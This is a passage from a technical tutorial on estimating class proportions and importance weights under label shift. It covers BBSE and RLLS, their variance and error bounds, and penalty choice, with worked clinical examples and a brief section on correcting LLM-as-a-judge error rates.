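This failure is easy to miss. The columns for viral and bacterial pneumonia are proportional in the population, but in a validation sample they usually differ slightly by chance. The estimated matrix then has an inverse, so the software returns a split between the two diseases that reflects only sampling noise.

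### Bias and weak discrimination

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the two-class formula for the flagged share as a straight line:

flagged share = false positive rate + J × true share

Here J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, known as Youden's J. A biased classifier flags too many or too few patients, but if the user knows the line, inverting it removes the bias completely. A classifier that discriminates weakly has a small J, so its line is nearly flat. Inverting the line is still correct on average in large samples, but dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the flagged share.

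The table compares the shared classifier with one that is heavily biased and one that discriminates weakly.

| | Shared | Biased | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positives flagged | 70% | 95% | 19% |
| Share of negatives flagged | 5% | 40% | 9% |
| J | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Flagged in the source (truth 10%) | 11.5% | 45.5% | 10% |
| Flagged in the target (truth 40%) | 31% | 62% | 13% |
| Estimate after inversion | 40% | 40% | 40% |
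| Error in the estimate if the flagged share is off by 1 point | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | 10 points |

The biased classifier is almost as good as the shared classifier for estimating proportions, although it looks very poor by ordinary standards. Only 21% of the source patients it flags have the disease, and it classifies just 63.5% of all source patients correctly. The weak classifier flags exactly the right number of source patients and classifies 84% of all source patients correctly, but its estimates of the proportions are much worse.

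Weak discrimination is common among language models that grade other models' answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured J for two such judges on mathematics and biology questions and found values from 0.09 to 0.67. The 95% interval for the lowest value was −0.06 to 0.25, so that judge may not have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones at all. By comparison, the judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had a J of 0.84. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², so halving J roughly quadruples it.

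The correction also depends on a good estimate of the error rates. Lee and colleagues calculate how many labelled examples guarantee that the corrected score is less biased than the raw one, for a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. By their formula, a judge with 55% accuracy needs about 40 times as many labelled examples as one with 90%.

If the error rates change between source and target, more data won't correct the resulting error in the estimate, and a small J also makes that error larger. Suppose the classifier flags negatives 2 percentage points more often in the target than in the source. Since 60% of target patients are negative, the flagged share rises by 1.2 points. The estimate then rises by 1.2 / 0.65 = 1.8 points for the shared classifier and by 1.2 / 0.10 = 12 points for the weak one.

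Fiedler shows that this happens with real judges. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.38 on biology answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Using the same error rates for two models can reverse a comparison between them. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected scores favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with shared error rates gave a more biased comparison than the raw scores.

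Fiedler calls this problem "calibration instability". In work on model judges, "calibration" often means estimating a judge's error rates from labelled examples, so the term does not refer to miscalibrated probabilities here. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. The models should not share error rates if the interval excludes zero, but sharing may still be wrong if it includes zero, because a small sample can hide a real difference.

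## How small samples make the weights unreliable

BBSE uses two estimates, the predicted shares r and the confusion matrix C. Both come from samples, so both contain chance error, and inverting C magnifies both errors. The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error over repeated samples.

### Too few target cases

Suppose for now that the user knows C exactly. In the shared example the classifier flags 31% of target patients on average, but in a sample of 50 the flagged share has a standard error of √(0.31 × 0.69 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. Dividing this by J = 0.65, as in the two-class formula, gives a standard error of 10.1 points for the estimated proportion of positives. Dividing again by the source proportion, 0.10, gives a standard error of 1.0 for the weight. The true weight is 4, so a user with 50 patients could easily get an estimate of 3 or 5. With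 5,000 patients the standard error is 0.10.

The weight for negatives is much steadier. Its standard error with 50 patients is 0.101 / 0.90 = 0.11, because the same error in the estimated proportion is divided by a larger source proportion. Classes that are rare in the source therefore have noisy weights even when the classifier is good.

A weak classifier makes the weights much less reliable. If it flags 60% of positives and 40% of negatives, J is only 0.20, and the positives' weight has a standard error of 3.5 with 50 target patients. Such a classifier needs more than 600 target patients to match the standard error that the shared classifier gives with 50.

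Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, calculated how this error depends on the classifier when the source is fully known. The example uses 100 target cases, 20% of them positive, and a score that follows a bell curve in each class. The estimate is based on the average score, which makes it a soft version of BBSE. AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, measures the classifier's strength. The standard error is 40 percentage points at an AUC of 0.57, 20 at 0.64, 11 at 0.76 and 6.4 at 0.92. Even a perfect classifier would have a standard error of 4 points, because the number of positives among 100 cases varies by chance.

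That last part of the error disappears if the user only wants to know how many of these particular patients are sick. *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias* (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021) includes a variance formula for this case. For 50 patients in the shared example, the formula gives a standard error of 7.3 points instead of 10.1.

### Too few labelled cases

In practice the user has to estimate the error rates too. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, give the variance that this adds under label shift. They have in mind a statistical office that labels a sample once, for example aerial images of roofs with and without solar panels, and then reuses the error rates in later quarters. Leaving out very small terms, the formula is

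```
variance = (q² × V₁ + (1 − q)² × V₀) / J²

q  = share of positives in the target
V₁ = TPR × (1 − TPR) / (number of labelled positives)
V₀ = FPR × (1 − FPR) / (number of labelled negatives)
```

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A validation set of 1,000 patients from the source contains about 100 positives and 900 negatives, so V₁ is 0.0021 and V₀ is 0.000053. The variance is (0.16 × 0.0021 + 0.36 × 0.000053) / 0.4225 = 0.00084, and the standard error is 0.029, or 2.9 points. About 95% of the variance comes from the true positive rate, which rests on just 100 patients.

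The two sources of error are independent, so their variances add. The table shows the standard error of the estimated proportion, in percentage points, for the shared classifier and the weak one.

| Target cases | Shared, C known | Shared, n = 1,000 | Weak, C known | Weak, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 35.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
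| Unlimited | 0 | 2.9 | 0 | 11.0 |

For the shared classifier, the labelled and target samples contribute equally to the error at about 600 target patients. Beyond that, most of the error comes from the labelled sample, so going from 5,000 target patients to an unlimited number only reduces the standard error from 3.1 to 2.9 points.

Which patients have labels also matters. Doubling the number of labelled negatives would hardly change the figure of 2.9 points, while doubling the positives would reduce it to 2.1. A validation set of 500 positives and 500 negatives would reduce it to 1.5 with no extra labels, provided the patients are still typical of their class.

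Solving Cw = r adds another source of noise to the weights because it divides by the proportion of positives in the validation set, which varies by chance if the patients are a random sample. With n = 1,000, this raises the standard error of the positives' weight from 0.29 to 0.48, even with unlimited target data. Converting the weights to target proportions and then to weights for the training set, as described earlier, also removes this extra noise.

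The estimate also has a slight bias, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. By the formula in Meertens and colleagues, the estimate in the example at n = 1,000 is about 0.2 points too high on average, compared with 2.9 points of noise.

Labelling target cases, where possible, may be a better use of effort. A random sample of about 290 labelled target patients would estimate the proportion of positives as precisely as 1,000 labelled source patients plus unlimited unlabelled target data. Kloos and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a classifier recognises 70% of positives and 60% of negatives in a population that is half positive. With 1,000 labelled cases from that same population, and therefore no shift, inversion has a typical error of 5.0 percentage points, the same as the plain count, while using the labels alone gives an error of 1.6 points.

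### When the estimated matrix is nearly non-invertible

The formulas above assume that the estimated J is close to the true one. If it isn't, the errors can be far larger than expected from any standard error. Suppose the weak classifier has a validation set of 200 patients, 20 of them positive. On average it flags 12 of the 20, but it flags 9 or fewer in about 13% of samples. The table shows what happens if it flags exactly the expected 72 of the 180 negatives (40%) and exactly the expected 48% of target patients.

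| Positives flagged, out of 20 | Estimated J | Estimated share of positives |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 9 | 0.05 | 160% |
| 8 | 0 | undefined |
| 7 | −0.05 | −160% |

A difference of two patients moves the estimate from 160% to −160%. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues warn that the inverted estimate "can be arbitrarily bad" when samples are small, because chance can bring the estimated matrix arbitrarily close to one with no inverse.

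### A bound on the error

Lipton and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in the weights. Write ŵ for the estimated weights, ‖w‖ for the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and c for a constant. Their Theorem 3 says that if n > 80 log(n) / σ_min², then

```
‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c / σ_min²) × ( ‖w‖² log(n) / n  +  k log(m) / m )
```

with probability at least 1 − 3k/n¹⁰ − 2k/m¹⁰. (The theorem calls σ_min the smallest eigenvalue, but the proof uses the smallest singular value.) The first term in the brackets comes from errors in C. It grows with ‖w‖² because any error in a column of C gets multiplied by that class's weight. The second term comes from errors in r. Dividing by σ_min² accounts for the effect of inversion on both.

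The reasoning behind the bound is fairly short. Let Ĉ and r̂ be the estimates of C and r, with errors E = Ĉ − C and e = r̂ − r. Then

```
Ĉ(ŵ − w) = r̂ − Ĉw              because Ĉŵ = r̂
         = (r + e) − (C + E)w
         = e − Ew               because Cw = r
  ŵ − w  = Ĉ⁻¹(e − Ew)
```

The remaining step is to limit the sizes of e, E and Ĉ⁻¹. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, shows that e is very unlikely to be longer than √(10k log(m)/m). A matrix version of Bernstein's inequality, a similar result, shows that E is very unlikely to stretch any vector by more than √(20 log(n)/n). The condition on n makes this last limit less than half of σ_min. The smallest singular value of Ĉ is then at least σ_min / 2, so Ĉ⁻¹ stretches any vector by at most 2/σ_min. Combining the three limits gives the theorem. Lipton and colleagues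 use the same three limits in a longer proof that expands the inverse. They get a constant of 80 for both terms, although their intermediate steps seem to give 160 for the first.

In the shared example σ_min is 0.068, so the condition becomes n > 17,200 × log(n), which requires about 210,000 labelled patients. Even then the guarantee is weak, because a constant of 80 makes the first term equal to ‖w‖². The bound therefore allows an error as large as the weight vector itself, which is the error from setting every weight to zero. With 5,000 target patients, the second term raises the permitted error to 8.7, while the actual standard error of the positives' weight would be about 0.11.

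The bound is loose partly because it covers every classifier and every shift with the same k, σ_min and ‖w‖. It is also set for near certainty, with a failure probability below one in 10³⁶ at these sample sizes, which is far stricter than any user needs. The condition on n keeps the error in C below half of σ_min, or 0.034. With 1,000 labelled patients, the combined error in the four entries is typically about 0.016, so most samples already meet that requirement. The theorem therefore does not show that an estimate from 1,000 labels is useless, and the variance formula is a much better way to plan a sample size.

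The bound is more useful for comparisons. It grows as σ_min shrinks, and its first term grows with ‖w‖², so large shifts need more labelled data. In the example, ‖w‖² is 2 without a shift and 16.4 under the actual shift, which makes the first term about eight times as large. By direct calculation, the variance that errors in C add to the positives' weight is 9.5 times as large.

However, the bound overstates how the error grows with the number of classes. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues object to the factor k in the second term, which comes from bounding the error in each class separately. The variances of the k predicted shares add up to at most 1/m, however many classes there are. Their bound for RLLS, which penalises large estimated shifts, omits this factor and needs no minimum sample size.

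### Warning signs

A negative weight may be due to chance or to a failure of the label shift assumption, as Damke and Hüllermeier note, and the sample size helps to tell which. If none of 50 target patients had the disease, the shared classifier, with its 5% false positive rate, would flag 2.5 of them on average. It would flag two or fewer, and so produce a negative estimate, in 54% of samples. But chance would be an unlikely explanation if the classifier flagged only 3% of 5,000 patients, because that is more than three standard errors below the 5% expected with no disease, even allowing for error in a false positive rate estimated from 1,800 negatives.

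Another sign is a small σ_min, because inversion can magnify an error by up to 1/σ_min, which is about 15 for the shared classifier and 36 for the weak one. Sampling noise can also make a non-invertible matrix look invertible, so it helps to compare the estimated σ_min with 1/√n. The variances of the entries of C add up to less than 1/n, so the matrix's total error is typically below 1/√n. If σ_min is no larger than that, the matrix may look invertible only because of noise. With n = 1,000, the threshold is 0.032. The shared classifier's σ_min of 0.068 is well above it, while the weak one's 0.028 is slightly below. With n = 200, the threshold is 0.071, and even the shared classifier falls slightly short. The check is rough and cautious, since the actual error is often only half of 1/√n.

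The most direct check is to resample. The user draws n validation cases and m target cases at random from the existing ones, with replacement, recomputes the weights and repeats this a few hundred times. With 2,000 validation patients and 5,000 target patients, the positives' weight in the shared example should vary with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the weights change sign or vary by several times their own size, they are not usable. Resampling can understate the uncertainty when a class has very few examples. For example, if the classifier happens to flag all five labelled positives, the true positive rate will be 100% in every resample.

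Weights that are correct on average can still cause errors when they are used. Li and colleagues used BBSE weights to build prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to include the true class 90% of the time. With 100 source and 100 target cases, the sets included it clearly less than 90% of the time, even though the weight estimates were unbiased.

### Simple repairs and their costs

The simplest repair for a negative estimate is to clip it, meaning to replace it with zero. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, which estimates how many people have antibodies to a disease, includes this step in its version of the two-class formula. Lipton and colleagues clip negative weights before retraining a classifier, because training with a negative weight would favour getting that class wrong. Clipping biases the estimates for rare classes upward. If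 none of the target patients has the disease, clipped estimates from samples of 50 average 1.9%, while unclipped ones average zero. A health authority that averaged clipped estimates from many small clinics would therefore report some disease even if no patient had it. It should average the raw estimates and clip only the result. With more than two classes, the clipped proportions no longer sum to one, and rescaling them changes the estimates that did not need clipping.

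Merging classes is necessary if the classifier can't distinguish them at all, but it loses the split between them. If the matrix has an inverse, it is often better to estimate the classes separately and add up the results. In the earlier example with three kinds of X-ray, the estimated share of viral pneumonia has a standard error of 17.5 points with 50 target patients, counting only target noise. The total for both kinds of pneumonia has a standard error of 8.7 points when the classes are estimated separately and 8.9 when they are merged first. Merging first gains no precision here, and it introduces the error of 4 points found earlier.

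Soft predictions often reduce the noise without requiring more labels. In the simulations in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019), plain adjusted count gave the longest confidence intervals of the methods compared, and its soft version gave some of the shortest. However, the classifier has to output probabilities, and a soft matrix may still amplify errors even if it is invertible. In the earlier example of a class so rare that the classifier never predicts it, the average predicted probabilities for sick and healthy patients are only 17 percentage points apart, so a one-point error in the target average becomes a six-point error in the estimated proportion.

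The *pseudo-inverse* is a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. Among the answers that fit the predicted shares best, it gives the one with the smallest length. Bunse points out that this choice has no practical justification, and *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) adds that the result may not be a valid set of proportions. The choice can also depend on how the user writes the matrix. Take the earlier classifier that recognises pneumonia but tosses a coin between viral and bacterial, and suppose the true shares are 15% viral and 60% bacterial. With a matrix of error rates, the pseudo-inverse splits the 75% equally, into 37.5% each. With the joint matrix it gives 52% viral and 23% bacterial, though the data support neither split. If the matrix is invertible but only barely, the pseudo-inverse equals the ordinary inverse and so doesn't help,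 unless the user tells the software to treat small singular values as zero.

*Constrained least squares* finds the class proportions that best reproduce the predicted shares, considering only proportions that are non-negative and sum to one. Bunse compared it with the alternatives on the 28-class text benchmark, using test samples of 1,000 documents. The table gives the mean absolute error per class in percentage points. For comparison, the average class makes up 3.6% of the documents.

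| Method | Hard predictions | Soft predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.54 | 2.46 |
| Each class against the rest, clipped and rescaled | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Inverse | 2.22 | 1.95 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 1.77 | 1.95 |
| Constrained least squares | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Constrained least squares, softmax version | 1.30 | 1.06 |

The softmax version writes the proportions as the outputs of a function that are always positive and sum to one, so an ordinary optimiser can find them. With soft predictions, constrained least squares halved the error compared with no correction. Correcting each class separately and then clipping was worse than no correction. The pseudo-inverse probably beat the inverse on hard predictions because it could be used at classifier settings where the inverse did not exist.

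Damke and Hüllermeier use constrained least squares as their default, which seems sensible when there are many classes. It requires little beyond some extra computation. With two classes, however, it gives exactly the clipped estimate, including the upward bias, and it still can't separate classes that the classifier treats alike. It also hides negative estimates, so running the plain inversion as well is a useful check.

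The most drastic remedy is to skip the correction. The algorithm in Lipton and colleagues sets every weight to 1 if the estimated σ_min is at or below a threshold, which the user chooses between 0 and 1/k. They don't say how to choose it, and a threshold that is too high prevents any correction. With 10% positives in the source, 0.10 would be too high even for a perfect classifier. QuaPy, a widely used software package for estimating class proportions, instead returned the uncorrected count if the matrix had no inverse, at least in the version Bunse describes. In the shared example, that would give 31% positives, while weights of 1 imply 10%.

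Setting the weights to 1 is sometimes more accurate than estimating them by inversion. With 50 target and 1,000 validation patients in the shared example, it gives a smaller typical error whenever the true share of positives is between about 4% and 18%. With 5,000 target patients, the range narrows to roughly 9% to 11%. But σ_min is 0.068 in both cases, so a threshold on σ_min would lead to the same decision in each. The decision whether to correct should also depend on the number of target cases and the likely size of the shift, and a partial correction is possible.

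## How RLLS penalises the estimated shift

RLLS adds a penalty on the size of the estimated shift, so a large shift has to explain the data much better than a small one to be chosen. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues work with the *shift vector* θ = w − 1, which is zero for every class if the proportions have not changed. Writing **1** for a vector of ones and subtracting C**1** from both sides of Cw = r gives

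```
Cθ = r − C1 = b
```

The row sums of C, written C**1**, are the predicted shares in the source, so b is the change in the predicted shares. In the shared example, the flagged share rises from 11.5% to 31%, so b is (0.195, −0.195). Solving for θ gives (3, −0.333), which means weights of 4 and 0.667 as before. The rewriting doesn't change the result of plain inversion, but it changes the effect of a penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero, because zero now means "no shift".

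### The estimator

Hats again mark estimates from samples. RLLS computes

```
θ̂ = the θ that minimises  ‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖
ŵ = 1 + θ̂
```

The first term is the misfit between the observed change in the predicted shares and the change that θ implies. The second is the penalty. Δ is an upper limit on the error in the confusion matrix, ‖Ĉ − C‖, meaning the largest factor by which Ĉ − C stretches any vector. From a matrix version of Bernstein's inequality, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues derive a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

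```
Δ = 2 log(2k/δ) / (3n)  +  √( 2 log(2k/δ) / n )
```

With two classes, 1,000 labelled patients and 95% confidence, Δ is 0.097. The problem is convex and has only k unknowns, so a standard solver finds the answer quickly.

RLLS chooses the shift θ with the smallest worst-case misfit when the true matrix could be any Ĉ + E with ‖E‖ ≤ Δ. The vector Eθ can be as long as Δ‖θ‖ and can point in the same direction as the misfit Ĉθ − b̂, so the worst-case misfit is exactly ‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖, which is what RLLS minimises. Because θ multiplies any error in the matrix, these errors matter most for large shifts and not at all for θ = 0.

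### Why the norms are not squared

Ridge regression, the best-known method of this kind, squares both terms. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues say they avoided a squared penalty because it may shrink large shifts too much. That is correct if only the penalty is squared, but not for ridge regression. The table shows the effect of changing the shift's size while keeping its direction and the penalty's coefficient fixed.

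| Misfit | Penalty | Fraction of the shift removed | Can equal plain inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsquared | Unsquared (RLLS) | The same for all sizes | Yes |
| Unsquared | Squared | More for large shifts | Yes |
| Squared | Unsquared | More for small shifts | No |
| Squared | Squared (ridge) | The same for all sizes | No |

The last column shows the main difference between RLLS and ridge regression. Ridge regression shrinks every estimate at least slightly, while RLLS leaves the inverted estimate unchanged unless Δ passes a threshold.

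The unsquared form also suits the proof of the error bound. *Statistical linear estimation with penalized estimators* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2012) had already analysed it for linear systems with noisy coefficients, which occur when a reinforcement-learning system estimates its future rewards. The paper also covered a squared misfit with an unsquared penalty, but left squared penalties to future work.

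### The error bound and its proof

Let Δ_b be an upper limit on ‖b̂ − b‖. Write L(θ) = ‖Cθ − b‖ for the true misfit and L̂(θ) = ‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ for the observed one. For any θ, the two differ by at most Δ‖θ‖ + Δ_b. Therefore

```
L(θ̂) ≤ L̂(θ̂) + Δ‖θ̂‖ + Δ_b       true misfit against observed misfit
      ≤ L̂(θ) + Δ‖θ‖ + Δ_b         θ̂ minimises the penalised misfit
      ≤ L(θ) + 2Δ‖θ‖ + 2Δ_b       observed misfit against true misfit
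```

This is the inequality of Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, and it holds for every θ. Now let θ be the true shift, for which L(θ) = 0. Since b = Cθ, the left-hand side is ‖C(θ̂ − θ)‖, which is at least σ_min‖θ̂ − θ‖. Dividing by σ_min gives

```
‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ (2Δ‖θ‖ + 2Δ_b) / σ_min
```

The error in θ̂ is also the error in the weights, because the two differ only by the constant **1**. Inserting the limits on the sampling errors gives Lemma 1 of Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

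```
‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ (constant / σ_min) × ( ‖θ‖ √(log(k/δ)/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) + √(log(1/δ)/m) )
```

The penalty coefficient should equal the matrix error Δ because, in the second line of the proof, a penalty of exactly Δ‖θ̂‖ absorbs the error term that contains ‖θ̂‖. Nothing else in the proof controls that term. If the user multiplies the penalty by some c below 1, the factor of 2 in the bound becomes 1 + 1/c.

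The proof compares θ̂ only with the true shift, so it still holds if the user adds constraints to the search that the true shift must satisfy. For example, the user can require every entry of θ to be at least −1, which rules out negative weights.

A similar argument applies when the label shift assumption fails. If the source error rates predict target shares that are wrong by a vector of length d, the bound grows by 2d/σ_min. In the earlier example where a milder illness lowers the true positive rate, d is 0.113 and the bound grows by 3.3, which is more than the length of the whole shift, 3.0. The actual error in the weights is 1.2, and more data reduces neither this error nor the increase in the bound.

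### Two improvements over the bound for BBSE

The bound for BBSE needs a minimum sample size because its proof inverts Ĉ, so Ĉ must stay far from singular. The proof above never inverts Ĉ, and this improvement does come from the penalty. Setting θ = 0 gives a penalised misfit of ‖b̂‖, and the minimum can't be higher, so ‖θ̂‖ can't exceed ‖b̂‖/Δ and the estimate stays finite even when Ĉ is singular.

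The other improvement, the missing factor of k in the term for target noise, has nothing to do with the penalty. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues get it by limiting the length of the whole error vector at once. With probability 1 − δ, that length is at most

```
1/√m + √( log(1/δ) / m )
```

For 100 classes, 10,000 target cases and 95% confidence, this limit is 0.027, while separate limits at the same confidence combine to 0.20. With two classes, the separate limits are slightly better. The proof for BBSE uses only the length of the error vector, so the new limit would also remove a factor of k from the bound on the squared error for plain inversion, or √k from the bound on the error itself.

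The bound also contains ‖θ‖ where the BBSE bound has ‖w‖. When there is no shift, ‖θ‖ is zero and ‖w‖ is √k. This change comes from rewriting the equation in terms of θ, and plain inversion would again benefit equally from it.

### When the penalty changes the estimate

Let θ₀ = C⁻¹b be the solution from plain inversion, which has zero misfit. Moving away from it by a vector v raises the misfit to ‖Cv‖, which is at least σ_min‖v‖, and lowers the penalty by at most Δ‖v‖. If Δ is below σ_min, any nonzero v increases the sum of misfit and penalty, so RLLS gives exactly the same weights as BBSE.

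The optimality condition gives the exact threshold. At zero misfit the first term has a kink, where its slope can be any vector Cᵀu with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 (Cᵀ is C with rows and columns exchanged). The inverted estimate is the minimum if one of these slopes cancels the slope of the penalty, Δθ₀/‖θ₀‖. This is possible when

```
Δ ≤ ‖θ₀‖ / ‖(Cᵀ)⁻¹θ₀‖
```

The right-hand side is never below σ_min, and in the shared example both are about 0.068. At the other extreme, RLLS sets the shift to exactly zero once Δ reaches ‖Cᵀb‖/‖b‖, which is 0.573 in the example. Between the two thresholds, the solution satisfies

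```
(CᵀC + μI) θ̂ = Cᵀb,   where μ = Δ × misfit / ‖θ̂‖
```

and I is the identity matrix. This is the ridge regression formula with a penalty that depends on the data. The next table gives the results for the shared example, using the exact C and b so that there is no sampling noise.

| Δ | Weight, positives | Weight, negatives | Implied positives | Implied negatives | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
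| Up to 0.068 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 0.070 | 1.92 | 0.75 | 19.2% | 67.7% | 86.9% |
| 0.080 | 1.32 | 0.78 | 13.2% | 70.5% | 83.7% |
| 0.097 (95% limit, n = 1,000) | 1.19 | 0.80 | 11.9% | 71.6% | 83.5% |
| 0.200 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 10.5% | 75.3% | 85.8% |
| 0.573 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 100% |

The estimated increase in positives falls abruptly just above the threshold, by more than two-thirds as Δ rises from 0.068 to 0.070. With the theoretical Δ for 1,000 labelled patients, RLLS estimates almost no increase, even though C and b are exact. It cannot return the true shift at this Δ, because its estimate can be no longer than ‖b‖/Δ, which is 2.9, and the true shift has a length of 3.0.

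Changing only the confidence level can substantially change the estimated weight. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári note that when the true system has an exact solution, as it does under label shift, a penalty set to the typical error may be preferable to one set to a high-confidence limit. In their convention, the typical error corresponds to a confidence of about 63%. Using that level in the formula for Δ gives 0.071 and a weight of 1.78 for positives, compared with 1.19 at 95%. The weight also depends on the sample, because with 1,000 labelled patients the estimated σ_min typically varies by about 0.008 between samples. One sample might therefore give the full correction and another a small fraction of it.

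At Δ = 0.097, the penalty removes 94% of the estimated shift for positives but 39% for negatives, because positives are rare and the data constrain their weight less. This uneven shrinkage means the implied proportions no longer sum to one. A user who wants proportions could rescale them, which gives 14% positives here, or could require them to sum to one from the start.

With two classes, that requirement makes RLLS apply either the full correction or none. The only candidates left are multiples of θ₀, and for sθ₀ with s between 0 and 1, the penalised misfit is (1 − s)‖b‖ + sΔ‖θ₀‖. This is linear in s, so its minimum is at s = 0 or s = 1. RLLS applies the full correction if Δ is below ‖b‖/‖θ₀‖, which is 0.091 in the example, and no correction if Δ is above it. Both ‖b‖ and ‖θ₀‖ grow in proportion to the shift, so their ratio doesn't depend on the shift's size. For a given Δ, RLLS would therefore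 treat a rise from 10% to 11% positives the same way as a rise from 10% to 90%.

### What the bound guarantees in practice

A user who assumes no shift makes an error of ‖θ‖. The bound for RLLS is lower than this only if 2Δ is below σ_min, which in the shared example takes about 7,700 labelled patients at 95% confidence. Noise in the predicted shares raises the requirement to roughly 13,000, even with unlimited target data. With 1,000 labelled patients, the first term of the bound alone is 2.8 times ‖θ‖. RLLS still has a limit on its error, unlike plain inversion, but the bound doesn't show that estimating the shift is better than ignoring it.

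The penalty stops acting long before that, at about 2,000 labelled patients, where the theoretical Δ falls to 0.068. The same order holds beyond this example. If 2Δ is below σ_min and the matrix error is within its limit, the estimated matrix's smallest singular value is at least σ_min − Δ, which is more than Δ, so the penalty is inactive. Therefore, whenever the bound improves on assuming no shift, RLLS and plain inversion give the same weights, and the bound holds for both.

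The sample sizes are so large mainly because Δ is a loose upper limit on the error in the matrix. With 1,000 labelled patients in the example, the actual error is below about 0.03 in 95% of samples, less than a third of the theoretical limit. With a limit that tight, 2Δ would fall below σ_min at roughly 700 labelled patients instead of 7,700.

### The much smaller penalty used in the experiments

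In their experiments, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues multiplied Δ by 0.01, which they found gave better estimates than the full penalty across various simulated shifts. In the next sentence, they say that a factor of 0.001 makes the bound larger by a factor of order 1/0.01, so one of the figures is presumably a misprint. A factor of 0.01 changes the 2 in the bound to 101, which makes the bound about 50 times as large, and a factor of 0.001 makes it about 500 times as large.

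In the shared example with 1,000 labelled patients, 0.01 times Δ is 0.00097. This is far below the threshold of 0.068, so RLLS returns the same weights as BBSE. It is also far below the typical error in the matrix, 0.016, so the factor of 0.01 shrinks Δ by more than is needed to correct for a cautious formula.

The weak classifier from the previous section, with 200 labelled patients, is a harder test. For that sample size, the theoretical Δ is 0.224 and 0.01Δ is 0.0022. The table shows the estimated share of positives; the true share is 40%.

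| Positives flagged, out of 20 | Plain inversion | RLLS, 0.01 × Δ | RLLS, full Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 9 | 160% | 160% | 10% |
| 8 | undefined | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | −160% | −160% | 10% |

The small penalty helps only when the matrix has no inverse, and the full penalty always returns the source proportion. An intermediate penalty would be better, but no penalty can compensate for a classifier this weak with so few positives.

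The factor of 0.01 can matter when some classes are very rare in the source. With ten classes and 10,000 labelled examples, 0.01 times Δ is 0.00035. In some of the experiments on handwritten digits, some classes made up only 0.1% of the source, so even a perfect classifier would have a σ_min of at most 0.001, and an imperfect classifier's σ_min could be below 0.00035.

Software may differ from the published formula. Alexandari and colleagues used the penalty settings in RLLS's public code when they compared it with other methods. The published formula allows negative weights, so RLLS can return them when the penalty is inactive, just as BBSE can. It is therefore worth checking which factor an implementation applies to Δ and whether it restricts θ to at least −1.

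Another limitation is that Δ depends on the number of labelled examples but not on the number of target cases. With 5,000 labelled patients, the theoretical Δ is 0.042, so the penalty is inactive even if there are only 50 target patients and the positives' weight has a standard error of 1. RLLS deals with target noise in a separate step that applies only a fraction of the estimated shift.

### Choosing the penalty without target labels

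Azizzadenesheli and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by standard cross-validation, but they don't explain how to do this without target labels. Cross-validating on source data alone would favour the heaviest penalty, because the held-out source patients have no shift, so the right answer is θ = 0.

The user can choose the penalty by splitting the validation set and the target set in half, estimating θ from the first halves for several penalties, and picking the penalty with the smallest misfit on the second halves. This check needs no target labels, but it measures the error in the predicted shares, not in the weights. For the weak classifier, whose J is 0.20, an error of 10 percentage points in the estimated share of positives changes the predicted shares by only 2 points. The check is therefore least informative for weak classifiers, where the penalty matters most.

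For the version with a squared misfit, Ávila Pires and Szepesvári choose the penalty without splitting the data. They try a series of penalties, each twice the one before, and choose the solution with the lowest unsquared penalised misfit on the same data. This changes the factor of 2 in the bound to 3. The unsquared criterion contains Δ, so the user still needs a figure for the matrix error.

The user can estimate Δ by resampling the validation set, as in the previous section, computing how far each new matrix is from the original, and taking the 95th percentile of those distances. In the shared example with 1,000 labelled patients, this should give a Δ of about 0.03, which leaves the inverted estimate unchanged. Like any resampling, this method is unreliable when a class has only a handful of examples.

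Simulated shifts are probably the best way to choose the penalty, because the user can measure the error in the weights directly. The user splits the labelled validation data into two parts and computes Ĉ from one. The user then draws artificial target sets of size m from the other part, with chosen class proportions, so the true weights are known. After repeating this for a range of proportions, the user picks the penalty with the smallest average error. The candidates should include plain inversion and weights of 1, since either may have the smallest error.

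The simulated proportions need to be chosen carefully, because they largely determine which penalty is selected. If the shares of positives all lie between 8% and 12%, a heavy penalty will look best, but the estimate would then miss most of a real rise to 40%.

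## Using the weights, fully or in part, to correct a classifier

A user who wants better decisions about individual cases can retrain the classifier on the source data, multiplying each example's loss by the weight of its class. Alternatively, the user can keep the classifier and use the weights to rescale its probabilities.

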